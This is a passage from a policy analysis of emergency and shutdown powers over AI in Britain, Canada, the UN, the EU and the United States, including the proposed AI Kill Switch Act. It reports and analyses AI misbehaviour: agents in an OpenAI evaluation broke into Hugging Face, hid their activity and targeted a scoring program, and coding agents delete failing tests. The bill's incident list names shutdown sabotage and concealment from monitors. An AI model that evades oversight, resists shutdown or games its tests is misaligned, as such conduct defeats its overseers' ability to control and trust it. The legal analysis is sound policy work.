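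Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, whereas Congress has to vote to end an American emergency early. If either House is away for more than five days, it has to be recalled. Even if approved, the regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can then make new ones and ask for approval again. A six-month halt to AI training would therefore need six or seven sets of regulations, each with a vote in both Houses. The government usually has a majority in the Commons, but not in the Lords.

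No government has used these powers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a consultation paper. Ministers prefer laws written for particular dangers, such as an interruption to energy or water supplies, because Parliament has already examined those laws and the people who must obey them know what they require. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on a public health Act from 1984 and a new Act that Parliament passed in less than a week.

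The official inquiry into the pandemic has since recommended a review of Part 2, including whether it could serve as a stopgap until Parliament passes a more specific law. The consultation closed on 4 October 2026, and the Cabinet Office promised a response within 12 weeks, by 27 December. A stopgap would matter more for AI than for power cuts or floods, because Britain has no statute on frontier AI that ministers could use instead.

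### Whether a feared system could qualify

The Act defines an emergency as something that "threatens" serious harm. A government lawyer could therefore argue that a training run already in progress is a "situation" that threatens loss of life, so the emergency has begun even though nobody has been hurt. The wording permits that argument, but accepting it would make the phrase "about to occur" almost redundant, since a minister could describe nearly any future danger as a situation that exists today.

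Evidence would also be a difficulty. Experts have identified ways that people could lose control of AI, but the House of Lords Library describes these as theoretical and their likelihood and impact as uncertain. The incidents of 2026 give a minister more evidence, but people eventually stopped the agents involved. A personal estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years does not show that anything is about to happen. It might persuade Parliament to pass a law, but if there is time for that, it is hard to argue that emergency regulations are urgently needed.

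Ministers would have a better case if a company planned to release a model next week and its own tests showed that the model could evade its safeguards. They would have a clear case if an agent had already copied itself onto health service computers and was disrupting care. Even then, British regulations could do little about a model that runs in the United States, beyond ordering British networks to block it and British organisations to disconnect from it. Some lawmakers have therefore proposed a shutdown power specifically for AI.

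### What recognition would change in Britain

ControlAI's British campaign asks the government to recognise the threat from AI rather than make emergency regulations, and ministers have already conceded part of its case. In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told Parliament that AI's "misuse or loss of control poses serious risks", in a written answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He did not call superintelligence a threat to national security, and a written answer carries less weight than a national strategy.

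The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) presents AI largely as something Britain needs more of. *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments*, by the trade body techUK, describes three pillars of the agenda for AI and other frontier technologies: building national capacity, speeding up adoption in key sectors and improving the government's understanding of the security risks. Only the third pillar is about risk, and it commits ministers to studying the risks rather than limiting them.

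The other obvious place to recognise the threat from AI is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The latest edition, published on 14 July, contains 95 acute risks, meaning sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The government classes AI separately as a chronic risk, one that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Officials also have to consider how AI could make the acute risks worse, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

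The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025) has an entry on AI that focuses on frontier models and warns that they may advance faster than safety measures. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to including them, but said that the science and technology department's own AI risk register already did (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The guide to the National Risk Register's July edition lists several new risks, including failures of digital systems and cyber attacks on data infrastructure, but no loss-of-control scenario.

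If ministers did add one, a lead department would have to estimate how likely it was and how much harm it would do. The department would also describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for other officials to plan around, and expert panels would review the work. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that the government uses these assessments to plan for the most severe risks. An entry would help the department argue for money and could lead intelligence agencies to give the subject more attention, but it would not place any duty on AI companies. Local bodies such as police forces and councils must by law assess risks and plan for them, but the national arrangements for doing this have no statutory basis.

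The register's method is also poorly suited to assessing the risk of extinction. Officials assess accidents over the next five years and malicious attacks over the next two, so a danger that may be ten years away falls outside both periods. They exclude "highly unlikely extremes" from the worst-case scenario. The impact scale stops at 5, "catastrophic", which is the score a future pandemic already has, so a disaster that killed everybody would score no higher.

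COVID-19 showed that recognising a risk is not enough to prepare for it. The UK government's risk assessments had included a pandemic long before 2020, but the Cabinet Office acknowledges that officials based the worst-case scenario on influenza. An AI scenario modelled on a cyber attack could leave the government just as badly prepared for an AI agent that spreads without anyone directing it.

### How strictly Canadian judges read an emergency

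Canada also has a general emergency law, and Canadian courts have ruled on whether a government was entitled to use it. The Emergencies Act of 1988 defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can adequately deal with. The situation must either seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety on a scale that a province lacks the capacity or authority to handle, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. The cabinet must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the situation meets this test.

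Justin Trudeau's government declared an emergency on 14 February 2022, the first under Canada's Emergencies Act. Protesters against pandemic restrictions, known as the Freedom Convoy, had occupied central Ottawa with trucks and blocked border crossings. According to Law360 Canada's *Division of Powers*, the measures banned certain assemblies, restricted travel, froze the assets of designated people and required financial institutions to disclose information. The government ended the emergency nine days later.

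The government had declared a "public order emergency", one of four types in the Act. That type requires a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in the law governing its intelligence service: espionage or sabotage, foreign interference, serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose, or activity aimed at violently overthrowing the government. Civil liberties groups and some protesters sued. In 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, as Mach (2026) recounts in *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*.

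The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld his decision on 16 January 2026, finding that the government had acted outside its legal authority and infringed freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026) explains that the declaration failed two legal requirements, since there had been neither a threat to security as the intelligence law defines it nor an emergency beyond both the provinces' capacity and the reach of ordinary law. The judges also rejected the argument that they should defer heavily to the cabinet because it is at "the apex of the Canadian executive".

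That is unusual. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) describes "reflexive deference" as the norm when common law courts review emergency declarations. The Canadian judges could go further than the American justices did in the tariff case a month later because Canada's Parliament, unlike Congress, had written a definition of an emergency.

The rulings do not make the Canadian threshold entirely predictable. In 2023, a public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau examined the same events and concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the threshold. The courts also took almost four years, including the appeal, to settle the question, and the banks had unfrozen the accounts long before then.

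An AI emergency would not fit easily into the category that Trudeau's government used. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, had no obvious ideological purpose. A "public welfare emergency" would fit better, because it covers accidents as well as natural disasters and disease. But the danger has to be "real or imminent", and the powers are narrower than Britain's. The cabinet could requisition a data centre or direct people to provide essential services, but the list of powers includes no general power to prohibit an activity such as AI training.

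British judges would not have to follow the Canadian rulings. The test in the British Act is whether a minister "is satisfied" that the conditions exist, which leaves more to the minister's judgement than the Canadian test of "reasonable grounds" does. But the British Act classes emergency regulations as secondary legislation under the Human Rights Act, so a court could strike them down, which it cannot do to an Act of Parliament.

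### A "threat to the peace" at the United Nations

National powers would be of limited use against a danger that could come from any country with enough chips. The United Nations Security Council can bind all 193 member states. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it can find that something is a "threat to the peace", and it can then order sanctions, interrupt trade or communications, or order military action. After such a finding, the Council still has to decide on each measure, and in many cases it only makes recommendations.

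The UN Security Council can also require governments to change their own laws. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security. It ordered every state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring such weapons and to control the materials used to make them. A resolution on AI could likewise require every state to license large training runs and report serious incidents. States would still have to pass and enforce the laws, and many have been slow to do so under Resolution 1540.

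The UN Charter does not define "threat to the peace", and the Security Council has used the phrase for dangers that had not yet materialised. A forecast about superintelligence could therefore be enough for the Council to act, even though it would not be enough under British or Canadian law.

The political obstacles to a Security Council resolution are much greater than the legal ones. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. China and the United States have the most advanced AI industries. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement measures, so the United States could veto an order to restrain its own companies.

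Two resolutions on disease are the closest precedents for the Security Council taking up something other than an armed conflict or a weapon. In Resolution 1308, adopted in July 2000, the Council stated that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security", but it made no finding under Article 39. The resolution dealt mainly with peacekeepers. In it, the Council asked the UN to train them in prevention and encouraged states to offer their troops testing and counselling. The next year, the UN's peacekeeping department and its AIDS programme agreed to work together, and the larger missions gained HIV advisers. The great increase in money for treatment came through the Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR, neither of which the resolution set up.

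Resolution 2177 went further in September 2014, when Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Council determined that the extent of the outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", close to the wording of Article 39. More than 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution, but it imposed no sanctions or other binding measures. It urged governments to send medical staff and supplies, and called on them to lift restrictions on travel to and from the affected countries.

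Much of the response was already under way. The World Health Organization had declared its own emergency in August, and President Barack Obama had announced the deployment of about 3,000 American troops two days before the vote. The General Assembly backed a special UN Ebola mission the day after the vote. This timing suggests the resolution was part of a broad mobilisation, so it is difficult to say how much help would have arrived without it. The resolution did not prevent new travel restrictions. Within weeks, Australia and Canada had stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries.

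The UN Security Council took more than three months to agree on a COVID-19 resolution, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization. An AI resolution would involve the same two countries and a much larger commercial interest.

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. Secretary-General António Guterres supported creating a new UN body to govern AI, while Russia argued that it belonged in specialist forums. The United States convened a second meeting in December 2024 and South Korea a third in September 2025. At the third, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads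 of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). No government appears to have proposed a finding under Article 39 at any of the four meetings.

### The European Union's ordinary powers

The European Union can restrict a dangerous AI model without declaring an emergency. Its AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

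The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a status the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold is a tenth of the California one used in the imagined American halt. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Under a code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

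The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including through access to its source code. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Article 93 also allows it, where necessary and appropriate, to ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The law uses the word "request", but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

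This is a far lower threshold than an emergency "about to occur". The definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety or society as a whole, so the Commission can act before an incident. Its restrictions also do not expire after 30 days or need a vote in the European Parliament.

The power has limits that matter for the most serious fears about AI. It covers only models on the European market, so an American company could give up its European customers and carry on training. A developer might also keep its most capable model for its own research and never sell it. The Commission's authority over that model would be doubtful at best, because the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The Act also doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Companies that released models before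 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

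## Emergency powers drafted specially for AI

Neither the United States nor Britain has an equivalent of the European Commission's power to restrict a particular AI model. Since May 2026, lawmakers in both countries have proposed powers that would go further in one respect, by letting an official order a shutdown within hours. Both are incident powers, so nobody would have to declare a general emergency first. The press calls both "kill switches", which is misleading for the American one. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and officials would get no direct access to its servers.

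### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) bears a drafting stamp of 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered the attack. The dates therefore don't support the concerns, described in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

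The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill also covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to outsiders through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

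The revenue test doesn't specify whether it applies to each model separately or to all of a company's large models together. If it applies separately, it excludes every new model until at least the January after launch, since a model launched in March 2026, for example, had no revenue in 2025. The sponsors presumably mean the models taken together.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds:

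- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". The examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, altering safety restrictions and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

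Only the second kind requires harm. Read literally, the others would cover a coding agent that quietly deletes a failing test so its work looks finished. Since AI agents do things like this fairly often, the Secretary of Homeland Security would in practice choose which incidents deserved an order. The main limit on that choice is that the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

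The power is narrower than some of its supporters suggest, because an incident must already have occurred. In a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only where it describes the tools that companies might have to maintain. The press release also claims that the bill addresses the case of two Anthropic models whose hacking abilities were so advanced that the Commerce Department used an export law against them. But a dangerous ability is not one of the four incidents, so the Secretary could not have issued an order on that ground alone.

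### From order to appeal

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. The Secretary would also have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

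A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't specify whether judges could suspend an order while reviewing it, but they could presumably do so under their ordinary powers.

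The emergency subsection sets no end date for an order, doesn't require the Secretary to renew it, and doesn't specify what a company must show before it can switch the model back on. An American national emergency must at least be renewed every year, and British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days. These omissions are probably the bill's most serious defect, and one of the easiest to fix.

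### What $20 million a day means to a large developer

The Department could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an emergency order, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. Other violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that unconfirmed figure is right, the company takes in about $192 million a day, and the maximum fine would equal about two and a half hours' revenue.

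A model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns over $20 million a day. If the $20 million daily fine were the only consequence, a company could lose more revenue by switching off such a model than it would pay for leaving it on, though savings on computing power would narrow the gap. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, and the same fine would be nearly 15 times that. A fine based on turnover would avoid this imbalance. The EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $2.1 billion for a company with $70 billion in revenue, equal to 105 days of the American fine.

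The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue. A judge could then order the company to comply, and executives who ignored the order would risk prison for contempt. For a large developer, that risk would be a much stronger reason to comply than the fine.

### Would the Hugging Face attack have counted?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the Hugging Face attack, but its definition of a covered incident applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it into bad behaviour, to find its flaws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation". The model involved had also not been released.

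Without the exclusion, the attack would very likely have qualified. The agents hid their activity and, in METR's judgement, mainly targeted the test's scoring program, which was not the goal OpenAI had set them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees, telling Reason that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". His description fits the hacking fairly well but doesn't explain the choice of target.

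OpenAI's lawyers would argue that the break-in at Hugging Face was part of a test, since the agents were still working on their assignment when it happened. The government's lawyers would reply that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. They could point to the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires "a controlled environment", and nobody controlled what happened on another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would still have a respectable argument. Judges would have to settle the question themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

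The government has the better argument, because the exclusion makes sense only for tests that stay contained. Developers need to be able to provoke dangerous behaviour in the laboratory without triggering a federal order each time. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that the exclusion ends once a system acts on any computer outside the test.

The model being unreleased is less of an obstacle. The bill defines a covered system only by its computing cost. Offering systems to others is part of the definition of a covered company, although Broadband Breakfast reads it as limiting which systems are covered. OpenAI would be a covered company because of its older products, so an incident involving its newest model could count.

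Even so, an order would not have prevented the attack, which had ended a week before OpenAI discovered it. The 15-day reporting period would then have run until 4 August. The Secretary could have kept the model switched off while OpenAI repaired its test environment, and could have made the company preserve the evidence. Those powers are worth having, but they are more useful for investigating an incident than for stopping one.

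The bill, H.R. 9917, is still in the House Homeland Security Committee and will lapse in early January unless it becomes law. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he should be well placed to reintroduce the bill next year if it lapses.

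### Britain's "last-resort" clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP from Leeds, proposed the British power in May 2026 in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Eleven other MPs signed it, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. Sobel worked on the amendment with ControlAI.

The clause would allow regulations giving a minister power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The power would exist only if the government made those regulations, which it could choose not to do.

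An emergency would exist if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system, acting alone or on a person's instructions, had caused or contributed to a compromise in the security or operation of a network that the bill protects, such as one that a hospital or power company relies on. The minister would also need reasonable grounds to believe that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

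The British bill's test requires a much more serious danger than the American one, and it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face is an American company whose servers are unlikely to be among the networks the bill protects, and the break-in posed no obvious catastrophic risk to Britain.

The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers of essential services. As worded, the amendment probably would not help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, because a system still in development is not available to the public and its existence alone does not compromise anyone's network. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the amendment would also help in that situation, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

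Superintelligence appears at the end of the clause, in a requirement that the minister report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence. If so, it would require ministers to write about superintelligence but would not restrict anyone who built it.

The clause is strongest on preparation. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure communications with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening after a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The American bill requires companies to be able to shut down but doesn't require them to hold exercises.

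Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House could end the shutdown by a vote. An operator could ask the High Court to cancel or vary the measures against it, and the court could order compensation. But the clause gives this right only against the minister's enforcement powers, which apply when an operator is suspected of breaking the rules. An operator that obeyed the shutdown order would have no express right to compensation, though it could still seek ordinary judicial review. This looks like a drafting mistake, because it treats a cooperative company worse than an uncooperative one.

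### What the British government has offered instead

The government had not endorsed Sobel's clause when Computer Weekly reported on it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated it on 16 June along with many other amendments. The Commons evidently did not adopt it. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling them a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it can compromise critical infrastructure. Sobel's clause would allow action slightly later, only after an AI system had compromised at least one protected network.

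One reason for the resistance is that some in government do not want the bill to cover too many subjects, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. This can't be the whole explanation, because ministers have made room for dozens of their own amendments. They may also think a shutdown clause is unnecessary because the bill already lets them direct regulated companies on national security grounds.

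The government's proposals in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would extend those powers. A minister could order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using, disable or remove a supplier's product if its use could put national security at risk, wherever the supplier was based. For example, a minister might tell an electricity network to disconnect an American AI model that was helping to run it. The minister could do this before anything had gone wrong, and the model would keep working for everyone else. Parliament would normally have to approve regulations naming the kinds of organisation that could receive such orders. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect at once, but would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

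On 19 October the government proposed another amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, was more critical, writing that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The amendment is mainly about gathering information. The bill was still going through Parliament in late October.

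| | American AI Kill Switch Act | British last-resort clause (Commons text) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred outside structured testing; only one kind requires harm | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to the compromise of a protected network, and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting commerce and intelligence chiefs | Secretary of State |
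| Scope | Systems that took over $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | Data centres the bill regulates, and AI systems in them that serve the British public or essential services |
| Duration | No end date | No end date; the operator must report and fix the problem before reopening |
| Review | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days, D.C. Circuit within 60 days; report to Congress with no deadline | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate; High Court for enforcement measures |
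| Compensation | None mentioned | The High Court may order it after enforcement measures |

### The case for writing the powers in advance

An order to shut down a model is useless if nobody has built a way to do it. The general emergency laws of both countries let officials give orders, but the equipment, trained staff and secure telephone line needed to carry them out must be in place before a crisis. Lieu's office points out that no American law requires developers to be able to intervene when a system misbehaves. Even people who distrust the government's power to issue orders could support the requirement to maintain a working means of shutdown.

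Shutting down the model would be effective in the most likely kind of incident, in which an AI agent breaks into other people's computers. Such an agent usually still depends on a model running on its developer's servers, and it must send that model a new request for each step it takes. If the developer stops answering those requests, the agent stops too, however many networks it has entered. This works only while the model's weights stay on those servers, which is a good reason to act quickly.

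Lawmakers can also set better limits when they aren't in a hurry. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for "confronting this before a crisis forces the question". In the middle of a disaster, legislators tend to give ministers whatever they ask for. A law written earlier can specify who decides, what evidence they need and where a company can appeal. It can also allow milder steps than a full shutdown. The steps in the American bill include slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

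The idea seems to be popular. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. But according to the press release, the question was about the capability, so the result is weaker evidence of how voters feel about a cabinet secretary ordering a shutdown.

### Objections

Thierer thinks such a power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack. The American text partly supports him. Three of its four incident definitions don't require harm, and a Secretary with a grudge against a company could probably find behaviour by its agents that met one of them. The company's first appeal would be to the same Secretary, and the order could last indefinitely. The D.C. Circuit is a real safeguard, but the company could lose many customers to a competitor if it were offline for a few weeks before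 the judges ruled. Making orders expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended them would remove much of the danger and still leave time to deal with an emergency. Adding a harm threshold to all four definitions would be a worse remedy, because it would stop the government from acting on the most important warning signs.

Thierer also expects companies to meet the federal standard and do no more, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". Any minimum standard can have this effect. The objection is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a requirement to be able to turn a system off, because that requirement leaves companies room to compete on everything else.

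A shutdown could also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. Hospitals, banks and utilities increasingly use AI models in their work, and some couldn't replace them quickly. The American bill requires the Department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but doesn't explicitly require this for individual orders, so a Secretary would have to treat it as part of the proportionality requirement. The British clause is less targeted because it lets a minister close a whole data centre, which would also turn off any unrelated services hosted there. The minister could instead shut down only the AI system, but the clause doesn't require considering that option first.

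Customers abroad would be affected too. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports emergency powers for ministers but told ITPro that they solve "only half the problem". He argues that Britain's dependence on American technology already gives foreign governments and companies what amounts to a kill switch over British infrastructure. Boost has an interest in saying this because he sells a domestic alternative, but he is right that a US government order could cut off a model that British organisations rely on, and a British minister would have no power to restore it.

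Both proposals are weakest against models whose weights are already public. A developer can stop running such a model on its own servers, but it can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. The American bill wouldn't cover most of those people, because they will never earn $500 million from the model. Under the bill, the Department would consider how companies release weights when it updates its definitions, which might bring more developers under the law but wouldn't recall existing copies. The British clause could do a little more, because a minister could close a data centre regardless of who made the model running there. Neither proposal would reach a copy on a private computer or in a data centre abroad.

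## How governments have already used extraordinary powers over AI

While lawmakers considered new shutdown powers, the United States government was already applying older laws to AI. Since 2023 it has restricted investment in Chinese AI, demanded safety reports from developers, sped up permits for energy projects, barred an AI company from Pentagon work and forced two of that company's models offline. Presidents declared national emergencies for the investment limits and the energy projects because they were worried about rival countries or a shortage of electricity, not about AI escaping human control.

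### An emergency over other countries' AI

On 9 August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency under IEEPA in Executive Order 14105, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). The order names AI, semiconductors and quantum technology as fields in which advances by "countries of concern" threatened American security. Its annex lists only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern. Biden found that American investors were adding to the threat, because they bring contacts, managerial help and talent as well as money.

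IEEPA suits this kind of problem. Because the threat and the companies receiving the money were both foreign, the president didn't have to stretch the statute, as he would have to do to stop a training run in California.

The order required the Treasury to write the regulations that ban investments. They took effect on 2 January 2025, almost 17 months after the declaration. They forbid Americans to invest in Chinese developers of AI for certain military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses. They also forbid investment in the development of any system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule*. Investors must notify the Treasury of deals involving some less powerful systems, starting at 10^23 operations.

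Few investors have had to deal with these rules. The Treasury estimated from earlier transactions that they would affect 60 investors and 106 deals a year across all three technologies, as Mondaq's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Proposed Rule To Limit Certain Outbound Investments* reports. It then received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In October 2026 the Treasury announced its first penalty, a $200,000 fine on the parent company of a Silicon Valley start-up accelerator for failing to report an investment of about $90,000 in a Shanghai robotics firm. These figures do not measure how much the limits slowed Chinese AI. The notifications would not include deals that investors abandoned because of the ban, and Chinese developers can raise money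 at home.

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into ordinary law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). The law firm Steptoe explains in *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* that Congress largely wanted to give the limits their own statutory basis rather than have them depend entirely on an executive order. The law expires after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026).

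The emergency has no such limit and is still in effect. Trump renewed it for another year on 3 August 2026, in a notice published in the Federal Register as *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026). He may have done so because the existing regulations rest on IEEPA and the Treasury has until March 2027 to replace them.

In October 2026 the Treasury proposed the replacement, which would drop the computing thresholds and ban covered investments in any AI developer from a country of concern, however weak its system (National Law Review, *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions*, 2026). The Treasury's reason is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold" can currently pick out the advanced models (quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight in *No Quantum Of Solace*, 2026). If that is right, the European and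 Californian laws have the same problem, because both rely on such thresholds, and so would any pause that applied only to "advanced" AI.

The proposal uses the term "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in certain documents, so in the proposal it includes factory robots and self-driving cars. A federal regulation that bans "super intelligence" may therefore be unrelated to the systems that Sanders and Casar want to prohibit.

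### Mandatory reports from developers

Biden's other major order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, applied to American developers. It used the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) without declaring an emergency. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' size and location.

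The order drew objections at once. Thomas Kimbrell and James Czerniawski, of the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and its foundation, criticized it in The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*. They argued that Congress had passed the DPA to prevent wartime shortages and that Biden was using it to regulate an industry without a vote. They noted that even developers with no government contracts would have to report, and quoted John Villasenor of UCLA, who warned that the reports would amount to "a target list" for foreign spies and hackers.

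The warning about security is the strongest of these points, because a file showing where the largest computing clusters are and how companies protect their weights would be worth stealing. The legal objection is weaker, because the DPA's information-gathering power also covers companies that have no government contracts. Kimbrell and Czerniawski also cited the Supreme Court's rejection of Biden's student loan relief and his vaccine-or-test rule for large employers, but both were much larger claims of power than a reporting duty for a few developers. The loan relief would have cancelled hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, and the vaccine-or-test rule would have bound every business with more than 100 employees. Their headline is also misleading, because the order they were attacking declared no emergency.

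The White House said in January 2024 that developers had to report under Biden's order. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

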